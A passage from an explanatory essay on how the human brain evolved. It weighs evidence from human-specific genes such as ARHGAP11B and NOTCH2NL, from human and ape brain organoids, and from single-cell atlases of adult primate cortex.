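SRGAP2C may also increase the number of neurons. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that macaques carrying the gene had extra neurons in the deep layers of the cortex, as well as synapses that matured late.

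### ARHGAP11B: a copy that needed one more letter

ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of ARHGAP11A, and at first it probably worked much like the original. Later, a single C changed to a G, which made cells cut the gene's RNA at a new place and remove 55 letters. Cells read RNA three letters at a time, and 55 is not a multiple of three, so everything after the cut now specified different amino acids. The protein lost its old activity and gained a new tail, which *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification* describes as essential for its effect on stem cells. A reconstructed version of the gene without the C-to-G change had no such effect.

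According to *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?*, the modern protein works in mitochondria, where it promotes a use of the amino acid glutamine typical of rapidly dividing cells. It acts mainly on basal progenitors, the dividing cells that have left the inner surface of the developing cortex. These include outer radial glia and the intermediate cells that produce neurons.

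Researchers have tested ARHGAP11B in more species than any other human-specific gene.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Added to mouse embryos | More basal progenitors, and folds in some brains |
| Mice with natural levels of the protein | Larger cortex and more upper-layer neurons, lasting into adulthood, and better cognitive performance |
| Added to ferret embryos | More outer radial glia, a longer period of neuron production and more upper-layer neurons |
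| Marmoset fetuses, with the gene under its own human control | Larger cortex with folds, more outer radial glia and more upper-layer neurons |
| Added to chimpanzee organoids | Twice the share of basal progenitors after two days, and three times the share of outer radial glia after ten |
| Blocked in human organoids | Dividing basal progenitors reduced to the chimpanzee level |

Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) reported the ferret results in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*. Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022) reported the organoid results in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*.

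The marmoset experiment is probably the most convincing of these. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that it used a primate and the human gene's own promoter, the DNA that starts the gene's activity. The gene was therefore active at about the right level and in the right place. But the marmosets were fetuses, so the experiment can't show how an adult with a larger cortex would think.

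The chimpanzee organoids match human evolution more closely but are a cruder test. Fischer and colleagues used a promoter that keeps the gene constantly on, and most of their comparisons used one human and one chimpanzee cell line. The doubling of basal progenitors is based on nine organoids with the gene and nine without. The extra division also delayed neuron production. Ten days after receiving the gene, the treated cells had made fewer neurons than controls, and they did not show an increase in upper-layer neurons until day 15.

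Fischer and colleagues tested the reverse in human organoids, blocking ARHGAP11B with a fragment of the parent protein, ARHGAP11A. The fragment could have interfered with something else as well, so they also deleted both genes from human cells and restored one at a time. Restoring ARHGAP11B brought back the outer radial glia, but restoring ARHGAP11A did not. They concluded that ARHGAP11B is both necessary and sufficient for the high level of basal progenitors in humans.

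That is a strong claim, and it doesn't fit easily with the cell counts by Lewitus and colleagues. If ARHGAP11B doubled the basal progenitors in a real fetus, each founder cell should yield many more neurons in humans than in other great apes, but they estimate that a human founder cell yields slightly fewer neurons than a gorilla one. Those estimates are rough. Organoids may also exaggerate the gene's effect, or other changes may partly offset it. Most of the work on ARHGAP11B comes from Wieland Huttner's group and its former members, so independent replication would be valuable.

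### NOTCH2NL: staying a stem cell for longer

Notch is a receptor on the surface of stem cells. When a protein called Delta on a neighbouring cell activates it, the stem cell tends to remain a stem cell instead of becoming a neuron. Delta on the same cell blocks Notch. NOTCH2NL genes are partial copies of the Notch gene NOTCH2, and their proteins interfere with this blocking, so the cell responds more strongly to Delta on neighbouring cells.

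Three teams described the effects of NOTCH2NL genes in 2018. One removed NOTCH2NL genes from human organoids, which then grew smaller and produced neurons too early, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*. Another added the NOTCH2NLB version to mouse embryos and found more radial glia at the inner surface of the cortex. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that extra NOTCH2NLB in human stem cells led to larger families of cells and eventually more neurons.

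The teams disagreed about which cells multiply. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* found that the NOTCH2NLA version increased intermediate cells in mice but not radial glia of either kind. The teams used different versions of the gene, which may explain part of the disagreement. In both results, though, cells kept dividing when they would normally have stopped.

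People with missing or extra DNA offer evidence that doesn't depend on mice or organoids. The NOTCH2NL genes lie in a region of chromosome 1 called 1q21, where duplicated DNA makes copying errors common. Lancaster reports that 72 percent of people with a particular deletion there have an unusually small head, and 42 percent of those with the corresponding duplication have an unusually large one. This fits a gene that promotes more growth the more copies a person has, but the deletion also removes other genes.

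The label "human-specific" oversimplifies the history of NOTCH2NL. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) compared 70 human and 12 ape genome copies and found that the region had duplicated repeatedly and independently among the apes. These duplications led to protein-coding copies only in humans, between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago. That period overlaps with the origin of SRGAP2C and the appearance of the genus *Homo*. The overlap is suggestive, but the range is wide enough to include many other events, and brains grew over some two million years.

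All 70 human genome copies contained NOTCH2NLA, but the number of copies of the other versions varied. NOTCH2NLB, the version with the clearest effect on radial glia, is therefore not a fixed part of every human genome. The versions are so similar that one may compensate for the loss of another, and DNA sometimes passes between them, turning one partly into another. But if losing a version makes little difference to a healthy person, its effect on the brain is probably smaller than experiments that force the gene to be active in mice suggest. Now that researchers can count the versions accurately, they could check whether people with more copies have a larger cortex.

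### Two genes at once

A human fetus has all these genes together, but nearly every experiment adds or removes only one. An earlier study combined ARHGAP11B with a gene that other apes share. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) combined two human-specific genes, apparently for the first time, in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*. They chose NOTCH2NLB and its neighbour on chromosome 1, NBPF14, because the two seem to have evolved together and are active in the same stem cells.

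The team used a robot to inject RNA from one or both genes into single stem cells in the brains of mouse embryos. They also put the genes into chimpanzee organoids. Neither mice nor chimpanzees naturally have the two genes.

| Gene added | Stem cells at the inner surface | Basal progenitors |
|---|---|---|
| NOTCH2NLB | More in organoids, no clear change in mice | No clear change |
| NBPF14 | Fewer in mice, no clear change in organoids | More |
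| Both | No clear change | More |

NBPF14 appears to work by tilting the plane in which a stem cell divides. An upright division leaves both daughter cells attached to the inner surface, while a tilted one tends to release at least one of them. In the chimpanzee organoids, the plane was tilted in 6 of 11 dividing cells with NBPF14 and in none of the 9 controls. With both genes, the planes looked much like those of the controls.

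Eşiyok and colleagues argue that neither gene alone would have enlarged the cortex. NBPF14 would use up the stem cells too soon, and NOTCH2NLB would increase the number of stem cells, but too few of them would go on to make neurons. The human cells that produced more neurons with extra NOTCH2NLB don't contradict this, since they already had NBPF14. But the team observed the cells for only two to eight days and did not measure the final number of neurons. The two genes together also did not raise the share of outer radial glia in the chimpanzee organoids. The experiment shows that one gene can offset another's side effect, but the claim that the pair enlarged the cortex is still an inference.

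If the inference is right, testing genes one at a time can understate or overstate their effects. A gene may look useless or harmful without its partner, and two genes that each have a large effect alone may partly cancel each other out when together.

### Hundreds of families, few of them tested

With a complete human genome, researchers could look for the remaining duplicated genes that only humans have. In *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution*, Soto and colleagues (2025) identified 213 gene families that had expanded in the human line. They found 362 members of these families in every modern human genome they tested and detected their activity in the brain.

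The team then tested nine genes in zebrafish, disabling the fish's own version or supplying RNA from the human copy. GPR89B and FRMPD2B stood out. The effect of GPR89B on brain size depended on the amount of the gene, and FRMPD2B altered signalling at synapses. Zebrafish are very distant relatives of humans and have no layered cortex, so these results can help choose genes for further work but are not evidence that either gene enlarged the human brain. A gene's activity in the brain is also a weak reason to consider it a candidate, because many genes active there have nothing to do with how humans differ from apes.

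Most of the copies may do little. *Influence of cis-regulatory elements* found that human-specific copies tend to be less active than the originals. The study also measured the activity of stretches of regulatory DNA from 26 gene families in two cell types. Between 12 and 34 percent of the comparable stretches differed in activity between original and copy, and the typical difference was only 13 to 20 percent. SRGAP2 was an exception. One of its stretches was less than half as active in the copies SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C as in the parent gene.

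### One large change, several, or many?

The duplicated genes are strong evidence against a single decisive mutation. SRGAP2C slows the maturation of synapses, NOTCH2NL keeps stem cells from turning into neurons, and ARHGAP11B increases the number of basal progenitors, which form later. No one of these genes could plausibly have all three effects. If each had a substantial effect, then several sizeable changes shaped the human brain, rather than one mutation or thousands of tiny ones.

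But the laboratory effects can't simply be added up. ARHGAP11B alone doubled the number of basal progenitors in chimpanzee organoids, and NOTCH2NL, HARE5 and HAR1984 also increase the number of stem cells or neurons. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes. If all of these changes had large, independent effects in a real fetus, the difference should be much larger. Some of the effects must be smaller in a fetus than in the laboratory, overlap, or be offset by other changes.

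Suppose that *k* changes each multiplied the number of neurons by the same factor, with a combined effect of two. Each would have a factor of

2^(1/*k*)

To produce a doubling together, three equal changes would each need to add 26 percent, ten would each need to add 7 percent, and a hundred only 0.7 percent. An experiment with nine or ten organoids per group can detect a doubling, but would probably miss an increase of 7 percent and almost certainly miss one of 0.7 percent. As with the HARs, large effects will tend to be proven first.

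Counting genes also understates the number of mutations, since three of these genes needed at least six. SRGAP2C needed two duplications and at least one later amino acid change to have its full effect, ARHGAP11B needed a duplication and a change to one DNA letter, and NOTCH2NL needed at least one change that made it code for a protein.

The evidence therefore supports several sizeable changes better than a single one, but it gives little indication of how many smaller changes accompanied them. The strongest evidence for a sizeable effect at natural expression levels is for SRGAP2C, which affects the timing of synapse development rather than the size of the cortex.

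## Human and ape tissue grown side by side, 2016 to 2026

Adding one gene to chimpanzee tissue tests only a gene that researchers already suspect is involved. Researchers can also compare human and ape brain tissue as it forms, then look for the DNA behind the differences. Great apes are endangered and strictly protected, and TU Dresden notes that researchers have no access to the brain tissue of developing apes, for good ethical reasons. Brain organoids, which biologists first grew in 2013, provide a substitute.

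A difference between human and ape organoids may help cause the larger human brain, result from another difference, or have no effect. The best test is to alter the feature in human tissue and see whether the tissue becomes more like an ape's, then make the reverse change in ape tissue.

### From a skin cell to a piece of cortex

Researchers take skin or blood cells from a person or an ape and reprogramme them into stem cells that can form any tissue. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (Schütze, Kolodziejczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method for growing brain tissue from these cells. The team put 9,000 stem cells in each small well, where they clumped into a ball. On day 4 they switched to a liquid that steers cells towards becoming nervous tissue. On day 8 they embedded the balls in a gel, and then kept them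 moving on a shaker. By week 8 the balls, now called organoids, contained cortex-like regions. The cells there had arranged themselves without further guidance, with radial glia around a hollow centre and neurons further out.

Tissue grown with the same recipe develops at different speeds in different species. In *An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain*, Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues (2021) found that balls of chimpanzee tissue developed faster than human and gorilla ones in the first few days, so they moved the chimpanzee balls to the second liquid two days early. Every comparison depends on decisions like this, because if researchers match the wrong ages, any gene whose activity changes with age will appear to differ between species.

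### Five extra minutes

The first detailed comparison mostly found similarities. Mora-Bermúdez, Badsha and colleagues (2016), in *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors during cerebral cortex*, found that 94 percent of the genes that distinguish human stem cells from human neurons were about equally active in the two species. Stem cells also divided at similar angles. The angle had been a leading candidate explanation for species differences, because it can determine whether a division produces two stem cells or only one.

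The clearest difference was in metaphase, when chromosomes line up before separating. At day 30 it lasted about five minutes longer in human stem cells than in chimpanzee ones, an increase of 40 to 60 percent. Human fetal tissue matched the human organoids. Orangutan cells matched the chimpanzee ones, which suggests that the change happened on the human branch, although the team measured only 16 orangutan cells from one organoid. By day 52 the difference between human and chimpanzee cells was no longer statistically significant.

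The cell cycle lasted about 45 hours in both species at around day 52, so the five-minute delay itself would hardly change the number of divisions. It might help cells distribute their chromosomes correctly. Mora-Bermúdez later linked the length of metaphase to amino acids in KIF18a and KNL1 that Neanderthals mostly lacked. Neanderthal brains were as large as ours, so a longer metaphase probably didn't make the human cortex large.

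The chimpanzee organoids also had nearly twice the share of one type of stem cell that is probably about to make neurons. This could mean chimpanzee cells stop multiplying sooner.

### Gene activity and the pace of development

Pollen and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing Cerebral Organoids as Models of Human-Specific Brain Evolution*, compared human tissue with chimpanzee organoids and macaque cortex. They found 261 genes whose activity in humans differed from both. Recently duplicated genes were overrepresented among them, and several of the 261 regulate mTOR signalling, which adjusts a cell's growth to nutrients and hormones. This signalling was stronger in human radial glia, and the increase depended on two receptors, INSR and ITGB8. Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues had also found more ITGB8 activity in human stem cells, but found the extra INSR activity in neurons.

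The mTOR result is more informative than a list of genes because it identifies two receptors that the stronger signalling depends on. It doesn't identify the mutations that made those receptors more active. Organoids also differed from real tissue in their metabolism, which is a particular concern here because the mTOR pathway responds to nutrients.

Inside Science's *Lab-Grown Mini-brains Show How Humans Differ From Monkeys and Chimpanzees* (2019) reported that Sabina Kanton and colleagues had compared human, chimpanzee and macaque organoids and found that human neurons matured more slowly than those of the other two species. Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues later found that the activity of several synaptic genes rose more steeply by day 25 in gorilla organoids than in human ones. Both results agree with the slow growth of human neurons grafted into mice.

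Slower development could also produce many differences in gene activity, even if only a few mutations cause the delay. If human neurons are a week behind ape neurons, hundreds of genes may differ in activity at a given age because the cells are at different stages.

### A change of shape, three days late

Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues looked at an earlier stage, before the organoids made any neurons. The brain's first stem cells are wide columns that later become thin radial glia. This change takes hours in mice but took several days in human and ape organoids, where the cells narrowed at their inner ends before they took on the identity of radial glia.

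Human and gorilla cells looked alike on day 3. By day 5, the inner end of a human cell still covered about 9 square micrometres, compared with 4.5 in gorillas and 3.6 in chimpanzees. Human cells became that narrow only at about day 8, and by day 10 human and gorilla cells were alike again. At that point, human organoids had 1.6 to 2.2 times the area of the ape ones, depending on the cell lines compared. The two-day adjustment for chimpanzees can't explain this, because the gorilla organoids followed the same schedule as the human ones.

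The human cells also divided faster at this stage, once every 18.8 hours compared with 22.1 in gorillas. Starting from equal numbers, after *t* hours the ratio of human to gorilla cells would be

2^(*t*/18.8 − *t*/22.1)

The team's growth model predicted 1.9 times as many stem cells and neurons in humans. By this formula, the human cells need about five days to build that lead, which amounts to almost one extra doubling. But the researchers timed divisions only between days 3 and 5. If the human cells divided faster for just those two days, their lead would be only about 30 percent.

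Even so, this is the most direct evidence for the extra early doubling that would give humans twice as many cortical neurons. Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues also cite anatomical comparisons in which the human cortex is larger than that of other apes but no particular layers are specially expanded, as would be expected from an early doubling.

To find out what controls the timing, the team measured gene activity in about 9,000 human and gorilla organoids at seven ages. One gene that stood out was ZEB2, whose activity peaked earlier in gorilla organoids. Its protein regulates other genes and helps cells loosen their attachments to their neighbours. By manipulating ZEB2 and the signals it controls, the team gave human organoids the structure of ape organoids, and vice versa.

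Because the effect worked in both directions, ZEB2's timing is a good candidate for a cause. But the team changed the timing artificially and did not identify which mutations delay ZEB2 in humans, or how many there are.

### Nearly 600 switches

Schütze and colleagues studied outer radial glia, which appear later. They painted the surface of human, chimpanzee and gorilla organoids with a dye that spreads along cell fibres touching the surface. They then separated the cells and sorted them by dye and marker proteins. They used an enzyme that targets loosely packed DNA to find the open stretches, where active enhancers usually lie.

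The team could match 225,395 open stretches across the species, and 599 of them were at least 2.8 times as open in human outer radial glia as in those of both apes. All 599 were also open in outer radial glia from human fetuses. HARs were about twice as common among them as expected by chance, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Because the team tested so many stretches, some of the 599 may be chance findings.

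The 599 stretches are linked to 589 genes, many of which help cells grow extensions. A radial glial cell with more branches may pick up more of the signals that keep it dividing, and would then produce more neurons. The team tested this idea by deleting either FAM107A or CNGA3 from human organoids. Either deletion left fewer outer radial glia with complex shapes, and deleting FAM107A also reduced the number of neurons.

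In the reverse experiment, adding human FAM107A to chimpanzee organoids had much the same effect as deleting it from human ones, and did not make the chimpanzee tissue more human. Schütze and colleagues suggest that too much of the protein is as disruptive as too little, which is plausible because they used a promoter that keeps the gene strongly active. The evidence so far shows that human cells need FAM107A, but not that its higher activity enlarged the human cortex.

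The evidence is weaker for the switches than for the genes. In the switch near CNGA3, a G has changed to an A in humans, creating possible binding sites for 11 regulatory proteins. When the team reversed this change and attached the switch to a test gene in human organoids, the test gene became less active. But silencing the switch in its natural place did not significantly lower CNGA3's activity, and silencing the FAM107A switch did not significantly affect its gene either. Other switches probably compensate, so being on the list of 599 does not show that a change is important. Schütze and colleagues expect many changes outside genes to have effects too small to detect easily.

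### Two genomes in one cell

The 599 switches could also come from far fewer than 599 mutations, because one mutation that alters a regulatory protein might open hundreds of stretches of DNA across the genome. Alternatively, each stretch might have its own mutation.

Researchers can fuse a human stem cell with a chimpanzee one to find out why a gene is more active in human cells than in chimpanzee cells. The fused cell contains both genomes and exposes them to the same regulatory proteins. If the human copy of the gene is still more active, the cause must be in the DNA near the gene, on the same chromosome. If the difference disappears, it came from something else in the cell.

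Suppose a gene is four times as active in human organoids as in chimpanzee ones, but in fused cells the human copy is only twice as active as the chimpanzee copy. Then

4 (total difference) = 2 (nearby DNA) × 2 (everything else)

Two organoids can differ in their regulatory proteins, but also in their age, health or surroundings. Fused cells avoid the problem of matching ages because the human and chimpanzee copies of a gene are always in the same cell.

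This method could help count the mutations. Each gene that still differs in a fused cell must have at least one mutation nearby, although neighbouring genes can share one. If most of the differences in human radial glia persisted in fused cells, hundreds of mutations would have to contribute, many of them perhaps neutral. If most disappeared, a few mutations in regulatory genes might be enough to explain them. Schütze and colleagues did not use fused cells, so their list is compatible with either possibility.

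A fused human-chimpanzee cell can't show how a genetic difference affects the brain, because both genomes affect everything the cell does. It also doesn't show which DNA letter is responsible, so researchers still have to mutate the candidate letters, as The Node's *Hybrid brains and the search for what makes us human* points out.

### What organoids leave out

*Human brain organoids come of age* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that researchers can now include several cell types that early organoids lacked, and can fuse organoids of different brain regions to imitate circuits. It lists immaturity, inconsistency and the lack of blood vessels as the main remaining problems. Without blood vessels, oxygen and nutrients don't reach the centre of the organoid, and the cells there die.

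Stress may affect the surviving cells too. In *Organoids Don't Accurately Model Human Brain Development*, Kwon describes a study suggesting that stressful growing conditions keep organoids from developing as real brains do. This would matter less if stress affected human and ape cells equally, but a method that biologists first developed for human cells may suit ape cells less well.

The number of donors is also small.

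| | Human cell lines | Chimpanzee cell lines | Other ape cell lines | Age of organoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues (metaphase) | 2 | 2 | 1 orangutan | 30 and 52 days |
| Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues (cell shape) | 2 | 1 | 2 gorilla | 3 to 10 days |
| Schütze and colleagues (switches) | 3 | 1 | 1 gorilla | 8 weeks |

When a study uses only one chimpanzee line, a peculiarity of that animal or its cells can be mistaken for a feature of the species. Adding a gorilla line helps, because the same peculiarity is unlikely to occur in both. Schütze and colleagues also found that their results agreed substantially with published data from six human and three chimpanzee lines. A 2026 comparison of humans and marmosets, *Coordinated neural progenitor adaptations contribute to primate neocortical downscaling*, used three lines from each species, which is still few for detecting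 small differences.

Neutral differences are harder to rule out. Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues found 297 genes more active in human stem cells and 283 more active in chimpanzee ones, a balance that neutral changes on both branches would produce. This doesn't show that all the differences are neutral, but a difference in activity alone doesn't make a gene a good candidate for explaining differences in cognition.

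Organoids also miss most of the later stages of brain development. The outer zone, where outer radial glia multiply in the second trimester, barely forms in them. According to The Transmitter, their neurons rarely reach normal size or electrical properties, although they mature further when researchers transplant the tissue into young rodents. Paola Arlotta's laboratory has kept human organoids alive for five years, and they acquired some features of the postnatal brain, according to The Transmitter's *Organoids*. Ape organoids of the same age would let researchers directly compare the years when human and chimpanzee synapses seem to develop differently.

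But an organoid has no body or upbringing, and it can't learn from anyone. The largest gap between toddlers and chimpanzees was in social learning, and comparing human and chimpanzee organoids can't show which of the organoids' differences contributed to that gap.

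## Adult brains compared cell by cell: cell types and wiring since 2008

Researchers scan brains and take apart tissue from people and apes that have died to learn how adult human and chimpanzee brains differ, since organoids imitate only a fetal brain. The results bear on an old disagreement among neuroscientists over whether the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that grew larger, or whether evolution also reorganised it, for example by changing how strongly its regions connect. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway was already arguing for reorganisation in the 1960s.

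The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel is the best-known defender of the enlarged-brain view. Her group counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei, then staining and counting the neurons' nuclei in small samples. In 2009 the group estimated that the average human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Among primates, brain weight and neuron number grow at nearly the same rate, and a primate brain as heavy as ours should have about 93 billion neurons, which is close to the human count. Herculano-Houzel concludes that human cognition depends mainly on the large number of neurons in the cortex.

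The count is good evidence that human neurons are packed like those of other primates, but it doesn't show how they connect. Ranking species by neuron number alone also gives some odd results. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, using a different counting method, estimated that the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice as many as ours. *A single-cell multi-omic atlas spanning the adult rhesus macaque brain* argues that neither brain size, cell number nor cortical area alone explains human abilities.

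### A stronger connection between language areas

The best-known candidate for reorganisation is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that curves from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, to the frontal lobe. In people it connects areas that help with understanding speech to areas that help produce it, and damage to it can disrupt language. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues compared the bundle in ten people and a few chimpanzees and macaques. The human bundle had a large branch into the temporal lobe that was much smaller or missing in the other two species.

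They used diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI that measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace likely routes from one small cube of brain to the next. But each cube is typically a millimetre or two wide and contains many thousands of fibres, which may cross or fan out. The method can't show which way signals travel or whether a fibre forms synapses where its trace ends. In 2017 Klaus Maier-Hein and colleagues tested tracing methods from 20 research groups on a simulated scan with known fibre bundles. Most methods recovered at least part of 90 percent of the real bundles, but they also produced many more false bundles than real ones.

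In 2019, Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues mapped connections across the whole cortex in 57 people and 20 chimpanzees. Connections between association areas, which combine information from several senses, were more central to the network in humans than in chimpanzees. Most connections found only in the human maps joined these areas, and some belonged to language pathways.

A connection missing from the chimpanzee maps may still exist in chimpanzees. Their brains are a third the size of ours, so scans at the same resolution blur more detail and can easily miss a thin bundle. In 2025 Yannick Becker and colleagues scanned preserved brains of wild and captive chimpanzees at high resolution and found arcuate fibres reaching the middle temporal gyrus, a ridge of the temporal lobe, though the connection was weaker than in humans. The human tract therefore seems to be a much stronger version of one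 that apes have.

Some of that extra strength may come from larger brain areas, because a bundle can thicken when the areas it connects grow. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Jorstad, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the human middle temporal gyrus as larger and better connected to other language areas than a chimpanzee's.

### The same kinds of cells

A type of neuron that only humans have would be stronger evidence of reorganisation. Biologists long sorted neurons mainly by shape and position, but they can now sort hundreds of thousands by gene activity. They break up frozen tissue, collect the cell nuclei and read the RNA in each one. They then use software to group nuclei with similar RNA, and count each group as a cell type.

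Fenna Krienen and colleagues published an early comparison in 2020, using 188,776 interneurons from humans, macaques, marmosets, ferrets and mice. Interneurons are mostly inhibitory and connect to nearby cells. In the primate striatum, the team found a type of interneuron that seemed to have no counterpart in ferrets or mice, though other researchers later found related cells in pigs, ferrets and mice. Marmosets also have the primate type, so it is far older than the human line.

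Three later atlases include chimpanzees: the one by Jorstad and colleagues, *Molecular and cellular evolution of the primate dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (Ma, Skarica and colleagues, 2022), and *Molecular features driving cellular complexity of human brain evolution* (Caglayan, Ayhan and colleagues, 2023).

| | Part of the cortex | Adults sampled | Nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, involved in reasoning | 4 each of humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets | over 600,000 |
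| Jorstad and colleagues | Middle temporal gyrus, involved in language | 7 humans, 7 chimpanzees, 4 gorillas, 3 macaques, 3 marmosets | over 570,000 |
| Caglayan and colleagues | Posterior cingulate cortex, involved in thinking about other minds | 4 each of humans, chimpanzees and macaques | about 149,000 |

Jorstad and colleagues found 57 cell types that all five species share. Caglayan and colleagues identified 22 types of neuron, all present in the three species they compared. Ma and colleagues detected several types that only some of the species have. But Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*, write that no known neuron type in the cortex is entirely specific to humans.

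The number 57 partly reflects how the team matched the cells. The software first found 151 groups in humans and between 104 and 120 in each of the other species, though extra sampling of human tissue may explain the higher human count. When a group lacked a match in one or more of the five species, the researchers assigned it to the shared type it most resembled. They could therefore have merged a recently evolved human type into an older one.

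The great apes also have these cell types in nearly the same proportions. Upper-layer neurons make up a similar share of the middle temporal gyrus in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, as expected if humans had one extra early round of stem cell division. But the samples came from one small region, and humans could still have a modestly larger share of these neurons elsewhere.

### Hundreds of changed genes or thousands?

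If the cells are mostly the same, much of the difference must lie in how active their genes are. For each of the 57 cell types, Jorstad and colleagues listed the genes whose activity in humans differed from that in the other primates. The lists contained from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 genes, or 1 to 8 percent of those active in the cell. They report that only a few hundred genes had a distinctly human pattern, and suggest that "relatively few cellular and molecular changes" define the structure of the adult human cortex.

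Klavert, Radjabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks*, found a much larger number in infants. They compared extremely rare prefrontal tissue from two chimpanzees no older than five months with tissue from three human infants and two newborn macaques. They found 12,908 changes in gene activity specific to human infants. They counted a gene once for every cell type in which it changed, so the total comes from 5,840 different genes. Comparing humans with only two other species also makes it easier for a change to count as human-specific.

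The same analysis gave 12,748 changes specific to chimpanzee infants. This balance again fits neutral change. Song and colleagues warn that most differences in gene activity between species are probably neutral, so we can't treat the few hundred genes in adults as a count of important changes.

To find the changes that mattered, Jorstad and colleagues looked for altered genes near DNA that selection may have shaped. Depending on the cell type, 15 to 40 percent of the human-specific genes lie near a HAR or a conserved stretch of DNA that humans have lost. Genes involved in building synapses are especially common among them. But HARs also tend to lie near genes that changed in other primates, so a gene's closeness to a HAR is weak evidence that its change mattered.

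A single-letter change in one HAR might make the gene PTPRG less active in some human neurons. The change removes a site where the regulatory protein TWIST1 could attach, and the human HAR is a weaker enhancer than the chimpanzee version. The surrounding DNA touches PTPRG in excitatory neurons, and PTPRG is less active in one type of human deep-layer neuron than in the other primates. Mice with mutations in this gene have memory problems. Each link is plausible, but the team did not change the letter back to see whether PTPRG became more active.

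Some differences from chimpanzees may not be new in humans. Ma and colleagues highlighted human interneurons that make tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to produce dopamine. Jorstad and colleagues found the enzyme's gene active in matching cells of humans, macaques and marmosets, but not of chimpanzees or gorillas. Perhaps chimpanzees and gorillas lost this activity separately, or an ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas lost it and humans regained it. The effect of this difference may be small, because most of the cortex's dopamine comes from other parts of the brain.

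### A common neuron that changed quickly

The atlases give conflicting evidence on whether human neurons changed unusually fast. In Jorstad and colleagues' data, chimpanzee neurons are more similar to gorilla neurons than to human neurons, although chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. Caglayan and colleagues found similar rates of change on the human and chimpanzee branches for most types of neuron.

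Starr and Fraser reanalysed published atlases to see which types of neuron had changed most. They found that common types generally differ less between species than rare ones. For humans and marmosets, the correlation between a type's abundance and the difference in its gene activity was −0.84 in the middle temporal gyrus, and results were similar in two other regions. Starr and Fraser suggest that a mutation affecting a common cell type usually does more harm, so selection is more likely to remove it.

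They then used gorillas to divide the difference between humans and chimpanzees into two branches. If *HC*, *HG* and *CG* are the differences between humans and chimpanzees, humans and gorillas, and chimpanzees and gorillas, the change on the human branch is

(*HC* + *HG* − *CG*) / 2

The human branch contributes to both *HC* and *HG*, while the other two branches cancel out. On the chimpanzee branch, common neurons had again changed least (−0.77). On the human branch this pattern almost disappeared (−0.19), mainly because of the most abundant neurons in the cortex, the excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 that carry signals from one part of the cortex to another.

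Starr and Fraser think positive selection is a more likely cause of the changes in these neurons than weaker selection. If selection had weakened, the neurons' gene activity would probably vary a lot among living people, but in samples from 25 people, it varied less than in any other type of neuron.

Many genes linked to autism are less active in these neurons in humans than in chimpanzees. Starr and Fraser used organoids grown from fused human and chimpanzee cells to check whether DNA near the genes was responsible. If the changes were neutral, the human copy of a gene should be the less active one about half the time. It was less active in 27 of the 32 autism-linked genes that had changed on the human branch, and in about half of those that had changed on the chimpanzee branch.

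This is some of the best evidence so far for many small changes. The differences in these 27 genes persisted in fused cells, which suggests roughly 27 mutations near them. Starr and Fraser also argue that a single large drop in one of these genes' activity would usually be harmful, which makes many small steps more likely.

The figure of 27 in 32 probably overstates the bias, though. It includes only genes that changed in the same direction in the organoids as in adult neurons, and the adult neurons already showed a bias towards lower activity in humans. Without that filter, the bias in the organoids was about twofold. The great ape samples also came from only four to seven individuals per species.

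One of the genes, DLG4, is only 40 percent as active in human neurons as in chimpanzee ones. Losing one of its two copies can cause autism in people. If losing a copy halves activity, a chimpanzee with one copy would still have 50 percent of the normal chimpanzee level, compared with 40 percent in a person with both copies. Starr and Fraser suggest that selection for lower activity made autism more common in humans.

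The researchers don't know what the benefit was. Lower activity may have slowed brain development, helped with language, or compensated for some other change, such as the larger brain.

### Glia and FOXP2

The proportions of neurons hardly changed, but those of some glia did. Caglayan and colleagues found that human cortex has a larger share of the precursor cells that develop into oligodendrocytes, which make myelin, and a smaller share of mature oligodendrocytes. They confirmed this under the microscope and found similar differences in other parts of the cortex, but not in two regions outside the cortex.

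A surplus of oligodendrocyte precursors is consistent with the late myelination of the human brain. Klavert and colleagues also found human-specific activity in cells at a stage between these precursors and mature oligodendrocytes. These intermediate cells make up about 5 percent of glia in the first year of life but 0.4 percent in adults over 20, so an adult atlas could easily miss them. Nobody has shown that either difference improves thinking.

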